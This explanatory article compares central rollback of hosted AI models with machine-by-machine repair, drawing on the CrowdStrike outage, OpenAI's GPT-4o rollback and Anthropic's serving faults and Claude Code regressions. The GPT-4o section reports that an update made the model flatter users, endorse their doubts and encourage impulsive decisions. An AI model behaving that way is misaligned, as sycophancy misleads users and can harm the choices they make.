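# Undoing a faulty AI update: central rollback of hosted models and machine-by-machine repair

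## What has to happen before a faulty update is undone?

A faulty update is a new version of a program or AI model that works worse than the previous version or does not work at all. Undoing it means returning every user to a version that worked. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a bad file 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), but its customers spent days repairing the Windows computers that the file had crashed. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return its chatbot, ChatGPT, to an earlier version for all users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and no user had to repair anything.

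CrowdStrike was the quicker of the two to react, but its customers recovered slowly because the faulty software ran on their own machines, which CrowdStrike could not repair remotely.

A *hosted model* is an AI model that runs on servers its provider controls and that people reach over a network through a website, an app or a programming interface. An *endpoint* is a machine at the user's end, such as a laptop, an office server, a phone, a vehicle or a sensor. The *running copy* is the copy of the software that produces the behaviour the user sees. It can be on servers in a data centre, as with ChatGPT, or on an endpoint, as with CrowdStrike's software, which ran on each customer's Windows computers.

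Models differ mostly in their *weights*, the numbers they acquire in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. In a product, the model also receives a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's text. A provider can therefore change a model's behaviour by loading different weights or by rewriting these instructions. Rewriting the instructions is faster but leaves the faulty weights in place.

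The *update channel* is the path by which a new or corrected version reaches the running copy. A *known-good version* is an earlier one that worked and is still available to run. There are two kinds of recovery. *Central rollback* returns all users to a known-good version through a change on the provider's servers. *Endpoint remediation* repairs each affected machine, remotely or by hand.

### Five stages of recovery

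Recovery has five stages: someone detects the fault, someone decides to revert, the provider withdraws the faulty version at the source, a working version reaches every running copy, and people repair the damage. The stages can overlap, and in a well-run service a monitoring program may carry out the first three automatically.

Published schemes divide the process differently. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response framework for AI developers, uses four parts: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Execution covers everything from the decision to restrict a model to the measures that put the decision into effect. Grouping these steps makes sense for the models the paper covers, because their developers control access to them. Software on other people's machines needs a finer division, because withdrawing a version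 and reaching the copies already in use are separate jobs.

The fault has to be detected, which is easy when computers crash but hard when a model only gives worse answers than it did last week. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by the US agencies CISA and the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, lists automated monitoring, internal testing and customer reports as ways to find a fault, and adds that social media may carry information missing from the formal channels. In a hypothetical scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company's security team learns from investigative journalists' reports that its model has been misused. A host has an advantage in detecting problems because every request passes through its servers and can be logged. The developer of an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download and run, can no longer see these requests after release (Tse,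 Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Deciding to revert takes authority as well as evidence. CISA, FBI and ACSC want written thresholds for acceptable error rates and a fixed process for escalating problems to senior engineers and managers. O'Brien and colleagues ask AI developers to settle in advance what will trigger a restriction and who may order it, partly because companies have incentives not to act. A company that takes a model out of service risks its reputation, its revenue and possibly a lawsuit, while competitors carry on. They also list measures short of a full rollback, including blocking particular users, capping how often people may use the model, switching off features and prohibiting high-stakes uses. OpenAI rewrote its model's system prompt as a stopgap the night before it began its rollback.

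An organisation's power to decide also depends on its place in the supply chain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes the AI provider responsible for returning to a known-safe checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). An organisation that has built a product on the provider's model can disable its own application or coordinate with the provider, but it cannot change the model itself.

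Withdrawing the faulty version at the source stops it from spreading. For software that customers install, the vendor removes or replaces the file on its distribution servers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that computers coming online after the company reverted the file were not harmed. The withdrawal did not repair computers that had already crashed.

The two cases differ mainly in the fourth stage, reaching every running copy. When the copies run in the provider's data centres, the provider changes which version its servers load, and the user's next message goes to the old model. The phone or browser holds only the interface, so withdrawing the bad version and reaching the running copies are nearly the same step. This still takes some work, since a cloud service may consist of thousands of physical and virtual machines, and OpenAI took a day over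 its rollback to keep the service stable. But those machines have one owner and one set of administrators, who can normally reach all of them remotely. Endpoints belong to thousands of different people and organisations. Some are off, some need a password or key that only the owner holds, and some will not start.

The provider also has to know which copies it has reached. CrowdStrike could track its customers' recovery because its sensors, the programs it installs on their computers, connect to its servers, and it could compare the number connecting with the number a week earlier. Without such a signal, nobody can say what percentage of copies has recovered. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change themselves in use, treats every rollback as limited to the copies and offshoots that someone has found and tested. On that view, a claim of recovery should state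 which of them are repaired, which remain inaccessible and what is still uncertain. The standard is strict, but it fits any software that users can copy.

The last step is to repair the damage already done. Restoring the old version stops the fault from doing more harm, but it does not bring back a deleted file or recall a message. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates two kinds of repair. If an agent (an AI system that takes actions for its user) has stored wrong information in its own memory, the operator can restore a snapshot from before the fault. If it has acted on outside systems, the operator may need compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset the earlier ones, such as a refund for a mistaken charge.

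### Four conditions for easy rollback

Rollback is easy when four conditions all hold, but each can fail on its own.

*The provider controls the running copy.* Suppose a shop's website chatbot starts quoting wrong prices. If the chatbot runs on the shop's servers, the shop replaces the model in one place. If the shop had given customers a program with the model inside, it could only offer a corrected version and hope that they installed it. Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, write that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, but a fix to downloaded open-weight models works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. They note that many existing safety protocols assume the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because they consider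 their proposed restrictions largely unenforceable there.

Whoever operates the servers controls the rollback, and that may not be the developer. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it in its own data centre is the provider for its staff, and can switch them all back at once, whatever the original developer does. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, advises organisations in that position to prepare their own automated rollbacks, with a human in the loop as a failsafe, so that they can return quickly to the last known good state.

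*A known-good version is ready to run.* An office can quickly reload last month's model if it kept the file, but otherwise it has to find another copy or train the model again. NSA and partner agencies recommend keeping an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof archive, along with its hash, a short code computed from the file that reveals any later alteration. The weights alone may not be enough. For an AI agent, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists other items to keep: the earlier configuration, the versions of the tools and programming interfaces the agent calls, the switches that turn features on and off, the rules that send requests to one version or another, and information on whether the old version can read the agent's present memory. A team that has never rehearsed a rollback is likely to discover a missing piece during the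 emergency, so the paper calls for a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore the old prompt.

Whether an earlier version is "good" also depends on which fault is being fixed. Last month's version may lack a security fix released last week, so going back to it can reopen the weakness that the fix closed. CISA, FBI and ACSC warn that attackers study patches to learn which weaknesses they close.

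For a remote repair, the update channel must still work after the product has failed. A translation app that produces nonsense can still download its next version, but a computer that crashes before it connects to the network cannot, even if the corrected file has been on the vendor's server for days. A fault's severity therefore does not determine how hard it is to repair. A model that gives dangerous advice may be simple to replace, while a trivial error in a start-up file can leave a machine unreachable. CISA, the FBI and ACSC say that situations where automated rollback is impossible need additional care in planning.

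*The fault left no lasting damage.* If an assistant drafts clumsy emails and a person reads each one before sending it, restoring the old version fixes the problem. If the assistant sends the emails itself, or pays invoices, restoring the old version does not undo those actions. Some of their effects cannot be remedied at all, so it makes sense to identify them before the update goes live, when the operator can still put stricter controls on the actions concerned.

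### Hosted models that are hard to revert

Hosted models are often, but not always, easy to revert. A hosted model runs on the host's servers, so the host controls the running copy, which meets the first condition. The host can usually meet the next two as well, because it can archive old versions on its own disks and reach its servers over its own network. But it may not have done the work needed to meet them, and some ordinary online services have failed to do so.

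In the outage of 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost both their usual network access and the separate emergency connection (Facebook, 2021). The failure also disabled many of the internal tools they would normally have used to investigate it. The company sent people to the data centres, where security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even for someone with physical access. Although Facebook owned every machine involved, its engineers had to work on site for a while, much as an administrator does with a crashed office computer.

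Even without an outage, a host can lose the ability to roll back an update. In Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Amazon engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri gives the example of an update that starts compressing data before saving it to disk. Once the new version has saved compressed data, rolling back would break the service because the old version cannot read that data. Pokkunuri calls such choices one-way doors, and says the most common reason a rollback is impossible is a change in how programs store or exchange data.

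Amazon handles this by splitting such a change into two releases. The first lets every server read both the old and the new format while still writing the old one. Engineers check that every server has taken the change, then wait, usually for a few days, before a second release starts writing the new format. If the second release goes wrong, the servers return to the first, which can read everything on disk. They cannot return to the original version, because it cannot read the new format. A hosted model that keeps notes about its users between conversations could have the same problem if an update changed how it stores them.

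Software on endpoints can also have a fairly good means of rollback. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike already let customers keep chosen groups of computers one or two releases behind on its sensor program, so that an older version was always in use somewhere. But the update that failed that month was a content file, which CrowdStrike sent to the sensors without offering that choice.

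## Why did the CrowdStrike fix take hands-on work at each machine?

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a Windows computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see programs start and files change. Between sensor releases, CrowdStrike sends out *channel files*, which hold patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. These files contain configuration data and no program code, so the company can react to a new method of attack without asking customers to install anything. The file that failed on 19 July 2024 was a new version of Channel File 291.

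### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, which the company released that February. This version added a feature to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, one way Windows programs pass data to each other. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs for each comparison, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. CrowdStrike released four patterns of this type in March and April, and all of them worked because each had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st place. The sensor therefore never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which had a specific value to match in the 21st place. The program that checks channel files before release approved it, because that program also used the definition with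 21 inputs. When a sensor applied the pattern, it looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list.

Windows can close an ordinary program that makes an invalid read and keep running, but an invalid read in the kernel can stop the whole computer with a blue error screen. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

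CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27. It published its first alert at 05:30 and had added repair instructions by 06:30. The fault could affect only Windows computers that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes. When the file was released, it was early Friday afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight on the east coast of the United States, where many office computers were presumably off.

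### A race at every restart

The sensor saves its channel files to the computer's disk, so a machine that had crashed still held the bad file and read it again the next time it started. CrowdStrike's driver, the part of the sensor that runs in the kernel, loads early in start-up so that it is already monitoring the computer when any malicious program tries to run. As a result, the machine could crash before the tools that administrators use to repair computers remotely were available.

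After a restart, the sensor could sometimes download the corrected file from CrowdStrike's servers before the computer crashed again, because it made the faulty comparison only when Windows next reported communication between programs. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to try a restart before anything else. It strongly recommended plugging the computer into a wired network first, because a starting computer connects to the internet considerably faster by cable than by Wi-Fi. Some customers got machines back by restarting them several times, according to Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message*.

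At ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina and has about 14,500 endpoints, restarting fixed most of the crashed machines once the good file was available. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) counts 8,647 crashes there, equivalent to about 60% of the devices. A technician was needed for 729 devices, or about one for every twelve crashes. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives a common description of the incident, that the repair required direct manual access to every affected computer. That description needs qualifying, because most machines at ECU Health only had to be switched off and on. Somebody still had to do this at each machine, and they had to know what to do. ECU Health's first crash reports came in at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike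 had reverted the file, but its email asking staff to restart their workstations twice didn't go out until 8:20 a.m.

Some of ECU Health's servers needed only a restart to recover. About 700 of the health system's servers deliver applications such as the electronic health record to staff, and they load a clean master copy of their software at every restart, discarding any changes since the last one. Roughly a third of these servers crashed. Restarting them removed the bad file, so they didn't need to download the fix before the file could crash them again.

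### Repairing a computer by hand

If restarting failed, someone had to delete the file without letting CrowdStrike's driver load. The instructions from CrowdStrike and Microsoft differ in detail but come to this:

1. Hold down the power button for ten seconds to turn the computer off, then turn it on again.
2. Go through the start-up menus to safe mode, in which Windows loads only a minimal set of drivers, or to the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs.
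3. If BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, asks for a recovery key, type in the key for that particular computer.
4. Open a command window, go to the folder that holds CrowdStrike's driver files, and delete the file whose name matches C-00000291*.sys. Leave every other file alone.
5. Restart the computer, which can now stay up long enough for the sensor to download the good version.

None of this is difficult for a technician, though there are minor complications. For example, the command window in the recovery environment opens on a different drive, so the technician has to find the right disk before looking for the folder. The larger problem was getting a technician, or a user with a technician on the phone, to each machine. ECU Health sent staff around its hospitals, where they put sticky notes on crashed computers that someone had already reported. On some machines they started Linux,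 a different operating system, from a USB stick and used it to delete the file. When nothing else worked, they wiped the computer and reinstalled its software.

Microsoft soon automated part of the job. CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024), dated 21 July, explains how to make a USB stick that starts a cut-down version of Windows, finds and deletes the bad file, and restarts the machine. Technicians no longer had to do the typing in step 4 or risk deleting the wrong file, but someone still had to go to each computer. CrowdStrike also listed a recovery key as a requirement for every machine with BitLocker switched on.

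Virtual machines were easier to repair because administrators could work on them remotely. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a larger physical one, and its "disk" is a file or storage volume. The system that manages this disk is separate from the Windows installation, so administrators could still reach the disk after Windows crashed. CrowdStrike advised customers to detach the disk of a crashed virtual server, back it up, attach it to a healthy server, delete the bad file and then put the disk back. They could also return the server to a snapshot from before 04:09 UTC, losing whatever it had saved since. By the early hours of 20 July UTC, CrowdStrike had also published an automated method for Windows machines on Google's cloud. A laptop has no such separate means of access unless somebody has set one up beforehand, and Microsoft later built recovery features for this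 purpose.

### Recovery keys

BitLocker protects the data on a lost or stolen computer. According to the security company Neodyme, it encrypts Windows itself, the drivers, other software and the user's files, but leaves a small start-up program readable. When the computer starts normally, this program uses a security chip to unlock the disk, and the user doesn't have to do anything. If the computer starts in an unusual way, the disk may not unlock automatically, and then only the recovery key, a 48-digit code unique to that computer, can unlock it.

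If a technician starts a machine from a USB stick to delete a system file, disk encryption blocks them, as it would a thief, unless they have the key. So organisations that had followed good security practice by encrypting their disks faced a longer repair than those that hadn't.

How much trouble this caused depended on where the keys were stored. Many organisations keep them in an online directory, and Microsoft told users to sign in on a phone, look up their own key and enter it on the crashed computer. CrowdStrike published separate instructions for fetching keys from half a dozen management systems. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Microsoft Azure* (2024) warns that customers who have lost a key have limited options, and suggests looking again wherever a copy might be.

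Some organisations had their recovery keys but could not get at them. One administrator wrote in an anonymous online post that the keys were in a service that required a login, and nobody could log in because the organisation's directory servers had also gone down. The post is unverified, and nobody seems to have counted such cases. The problem can easily arise, though, because the servers that check passwords in a Windows office often run the same security software as the laptops. A printed list of the keys in a safe would have been enough to get around it.

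University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) reports that many IT administrators had no access to their recovery keys and so could not recover their machines. The university's security researchers worked out a solution for its systems and checked it with CrowdStrike and the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cyber security agency. At Stanford the incident led to more than 700 requests for help, and Stanford University IT's *When and how would I need to retrieve my computer's encryption recovery* reports that people needed recovery keys "in great numbers". TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported a method that might let some administrators recover machines without the key.

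Having the recovery keys to hand sped up repairs at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia, where the faulty file crashed hundreds of PCs and at least 100 servers. The firm had the keys for all its PCs, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *How a Cheap Barcode Scanner Helped Fix CrowdStrike'd Windows PCs*, but typing 48 digits into each one would have been slow and prone to error. Rob Woltz, a systems engineer there, remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard while it starts up. He and colleagues wrote a script that turned each key into a barcode, bought a scanner at an office supply shop and scanned the keys in. TechSpot reports that the firm was running again within a few hours.

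Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm that follows the company, saw a general weakness in Microsoft's own tools, which gave customers little help in recovering a Windows system from a BitLocker-protected disk. The next release of Windows 11 was about to turn on encryption by default for more new installations, so organisations that do not manage their keys in advance may have more trouble recovering from the next incident of this kind.

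### How long recovery took

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed (*One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). By the afternoon of 24 July, five days after the crashes, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%.

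CrowdStrike based these percentages on all its Windows sensors, including many on computers that had never crashed, and people have often misread them. SC Media's *CrowdStrike CEO says 97% of Windows systems back online* (2024), for instance, reported that 97% of *impacted* computers were running again. If half of all the computers had crashed, 97% online overall would mean that only 94% of the crashed machines were back. If a smaller share had crashed, the gap between the two figures would be wider.

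The measure also stops being useful near the end of the recovery. CrowdStrike notes that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, for example because people go on holiday or replace their computers. At 99%, the shortfall was no larger than this normal variation, so nobody could tell from the figure whether any machines were still down. If at least 8.5 million computers had the sensor, 1% is at least 85,000 computers.

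A connected sensor shows that a computer has started and reached the internet, but not that the hospital or airline that owns it is working normally. Tully and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, came closer to measuring that. They used a system they already had for detecting ransomware attacks on hospitals. It scanned hospitals' public internet addresses about every three hours and logged which ones responded. They counted a network as down when the number of responses fell at least two standard deviations below its average over the previous two weeks. A second scan tested the links through which outside programs request patient records.

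Of the 2,232 US hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had a disruption that the scans could detect immediately after the update. The team identified 1,098 services that went down and judged 239 of them to bear directly on patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans, fetal monitoring and staff access to patient records. Most places recovered fairly quickly, with 58.1% back within six hours and 7.8% down for more than 48 hours. The paper describes these two percentages as shares of services, but the numbers fit the 553 hospitals whose outages the address scan detected. The median outage for the patient-record links was 5.1 hours.

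These times are shorter than the days of repair that people generally describe, probably in part because the scans reached only servers that face the public internet, not the PCs at nurses' desks. Those servers often sit together in one or two rooms, and a hospital's IT staff would tend to repair them first. At ECU Health, the electronic health record stayed up throughout, partly because few people were using it at that hour and many of its servers were idle, but staff at crashed workstations could not open it. Tully and colleagues note that the scans could also err in the other direction, because a system that looked down from outside might still have been running inside the hospital. Their sample is also limited to hospitals that use Epic's record software and have services visible from the internet.

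Dennis and colleagues report that most devices across ECU Health were working within 24 hours. The last command centre closed at 8:18 on Saturday morning, about 31 hours after CrowdStrike reverted the file. Dennis and colleagues think the recovery could have gone faster, because more than two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive on duty.

### Delta Air Lines

Delta took much longer to recover than most other airlines. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that most others had restarted their systems within hours and were running normally after the weekend, but Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights over five days. United cancelled about 1,500. Delta said in its lawsuit that roughly 1.3 million people were affected and that its direct losses were more than $500 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

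Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, has said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. NHPR's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* reports that the failure also badly disrupted the system that matches pilots and flight attendants to flights. This may explain why the trouble lasted so long. Even after repairing every server, an airline can be unable to fly because its crews are in the wrong cities and need a new schedule. Each day's cancellations then leave more crews out of place. CrowdStrike's count of connected sensors would have included Delta's repaired servers as soon as they came online, even if the airline was still cancelling flights.

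The companies disagree about why Delta did so much worse than its competitors. Bastian says Delta had more to repair because it relied more heavily on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than any other airline. CrowdStrike disputes this, and its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, argues that Delta "vastly underinvested in its critical infrastructure". Microsoft's lawyer wrote in 2024 that Delta had apparently not modernised its systems as its competitors had. This accusation has some support from Delta's pilots' union, which has no stake in defending CrowdStrike and has complained that the crew scheduling system dates from the 1980s and has not had timely upgrades. Both explanations could be true, since Delta could have had more machines to repair and an older system to restart.

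They also disagree about the offer of help. Fortune (2024) reports that CrowdStrike says its chief executive, George Kurtz, contacted Bastian personally and got no answer, while Bastian says the company offered only free consulting advice. It is doubtful that outside experts could have made much difference, since the job consisted largely of going from one server to the next, though extra workers would presumably have been welcome.

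Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike countersued. Delta mainly argues that the crash would have shown up if CrowdStrike had tried the file on a single computer before releasing it. CrowdStrike accepts that it caused the outage but disputes that it owes Delta for all that followed. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike and Delta Fight Over Who's to Blame* reports its lawyer's view that its liability should be under $10 million. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case go ahead. According to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, Delta may try to prove gross negligence. It may also pursue a claim of computer trespass and a narrower claim that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an unauthorised "back door" into its systems. Those last two claims concern CrowdStrike's access to Delta's machines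 rather than the quality of the file.

The US Department of Transportation has since closed its investigation into Delta's slow recovery and treatment of passengers, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. A group of passengers who sued CrowdStrike over delayed and cancelled flights lost in the district court in June 2025 and again on appeal in May 2026. Delta's suit against CrowdStrike was still in discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its evidence, according to CrowdStrike's financial report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026. The company told investors that it could not yet estimate what the outstanding claims might cost.

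## How does a provider revert a hosted model, and how long has it taken?

A provider repairs a hosted model in its data centres, without anyone having to visit users' laptops. It gets the earlier version running on enough machines and then sends users' requests to them.

A provider stores each version of a model's weights as a set of files. A server has to load one version into the memory of its AI chips before it can answer requests. Large models don't fit on a single chip. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spreads each model over tens of chips or more, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Each group of chips works as one unit, and a large service runs many groups with identical copies of the model. A program called a load balancer assigns each incoming request to one of these groups.

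Providers rarely publish their exact procedures, but a rollback of the weights goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers stop sending new requests to some of the groups and let them finish the answers in progress.
2. Those groups load the earlier weights, and engineers check that they respond normally.
3. The load balancer gives them a small share of users' requests while engineers watch error rates and response times.
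4. If all is well, the share grows, and the next batch of groups leaves service to load the earlier weights.
5. The cycle repeats until no group runs the faulty version.

How long a rollback takes depends heavily on spare capacity. Suppose a provider has 100 groups and needs 90 of them to keep up with demand. It can convert only ten at a time, so the rollback takes ten rounds, or 20 hours if each round takes two hours with its checks. If the provider needs only 50 groups to meet demand, it can finish in two rounds, or four hours. Few providers have that much spare capacity. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry" and that demand had stretched its own systems, particularly at peak hours.

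The switch also creates extra work. Serving software usually saves its processing of a conversation so that it doesn't have to start again from the first line with every message. A different model can't use this saved work. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, its program for writing software with Claude, warns users that after a change of model in mid-conversation, the next response requires re-reading the whole history. A rollback would require the same re-reading for every open conversation it touches, while some of the servers are out of service.

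If the old version is still running somewhere with enough capacity, the provider can redirect traffic to it without loading it again. OpenAI did something similar on 14 July 2026, although the fault was in the delivery of ChatGPT's web pages and not in a model. OpenAI (2026) reports that a routing change had overloaded a small part of its capacity with web traffic. Engineers returned the traffic to the standard deployment at 5:18 p.m. Pacific time, and service recovered about a minute later.

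That outage lasted 40 minutes, and its cause shows why engineers normally avoid moving everybody at once. The company is adding limits on how much traffic staff can shift in one step of a staged rollout, which releases an update to successively larger groups. Similar limits would slow a rollback, so engineers need a way to override them when the version in use is doing serious harm.

### What the provider can revert

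Besides the weights, a provider may need to revert three things that can make a good model behave badly.

The system prompt is the quickest part to change. A provider that stores it on its own servers can apply new wording from the next message without reloading the model.

The serving software loads the weights, routes requests and chooses words from the model's output. To revert it, the provider changes programs or settings on its machines, and may have to do this separately for each kind of chip it uses.

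The client program is the part of the service that runs on the user's own machine. A website is easy to revert because the browser fetches most of it again at each visit, but an installed program changes only when that machine installs another version.

Users can't easily tell which of the four has changed. Willison (2025) recalls in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. If a provider keeps to that rule, a drop in quality under the same version number must come from something other than the weights.

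### GPT-4o, April 2025

The ChatGPT rollback is the clearest case of a provider going back to earlier weights. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. New training had made this version flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable.

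Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and an overloaded service would have been worse for most of them than the flattery.

OpenAI restored the old model for free users first, so paid subscribers had the faulty one for longer. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paid subscribers.

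The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, and the rollback took only one of them. Even if the provider had switched versions instantly on the Monday, users would have had the faulty version for most of that time, although the new prompt softened its effects on the last day.

### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's problems a few months later lasted much longer. They came from three overlapping faults in the serving software, not from the model weights, and Anthropic fixed them on different dates for different models.

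Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised software, so a change that works on one can fail on another. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility of using several kinds of chip is worth slower development and a worse customer experience.

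The first fault began on 5 August, when the load balancer started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, support for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

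Undoing the 29 August change would presumably have brought the share back down within hours, but Anthropic did not immediately connect that change with the rise in complaints. Its routine tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September, and *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on its status page, gives that day as the end of the fault. But the rollout took two weeks. It was complete on Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. This doesn't necessarily mean that the clouds were hard to update, because there was little reason to hurry. At its worst the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud, and on Google's it affected fewer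 than one in 250,000.

The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied to its TPU servers on 25 August. The setting occasionally made very unlikely text likely, so an answer in English might suddenly contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain obvious errors. In a notice that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a botched update to its serving software had affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 2 a.m. UTC on 28 August, and that it had then rolled the update back for that model. This is very probably the same fault, because the dates and the model match. Sonnet 4 was affected until 2 September, five days longer.

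The third fault also involved TPUs and was harder to find. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the serving software draws one from the most likely candidates. Ranking the candidates takes time when the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely word. A workaround for a related problem had suppressed the bug since December 2024 without the engineers realizing it. In late August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

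Anthropic rolled back the rewrite one model at a time. McAllister reports that the company did this for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug. It also rolled back Sonnet 4, although its engineers had failed to reproduce the bug there. Central control makes this sort of caution practical. A vendor that had to ask every customer to reinstall something would probably want better evidence first.

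The rollback was only a temporary solution because the older code still contained the approximate method. Anthropic later replaced that method with an exact but slightly less efficient one, and worked with the compiler's developers on the bug.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, which also affected two related products. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

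On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, the model had sometimes taken so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once. A bug made it do so again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101.

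On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between Claude's actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. It removed the instruction on 20 April in version 2.1.116.

The version numbers belong to the client program, so Anthropic had to ship its corrected prompt in a release that users' machines installed, whereas OpenAI could change ChatGPT's system prompt overnight on its own servers. Anthropic's changelog also lists the 7 April change under a numbered release, version 2.1.94. That version returned the default effort level to high for Team and Enterprise customers, people who pay through the API and those who use Claude through other companies' clouds. The list omits Pro and Max, the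 plans for individual subscribers. Anthropic's later release notes record the same change for these plans on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in a version that ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April. If the notes are complete, individual subscribers waited 15 days longer than business customers, and the last of the three problems ended two days after the date Anthropic gives.

The rollback was only partly central, because how soon a user got each fix depended on how they had installed the program. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the standard installation checks for updates at startup and periodically while running, and downloads them in the background. An update takes effect the next time the user starts the program. People who leave sessions open for days would therefore have received the 10 April fix late. They were also the most likely to trigger the bug, which only affected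 sessions that had been idle.

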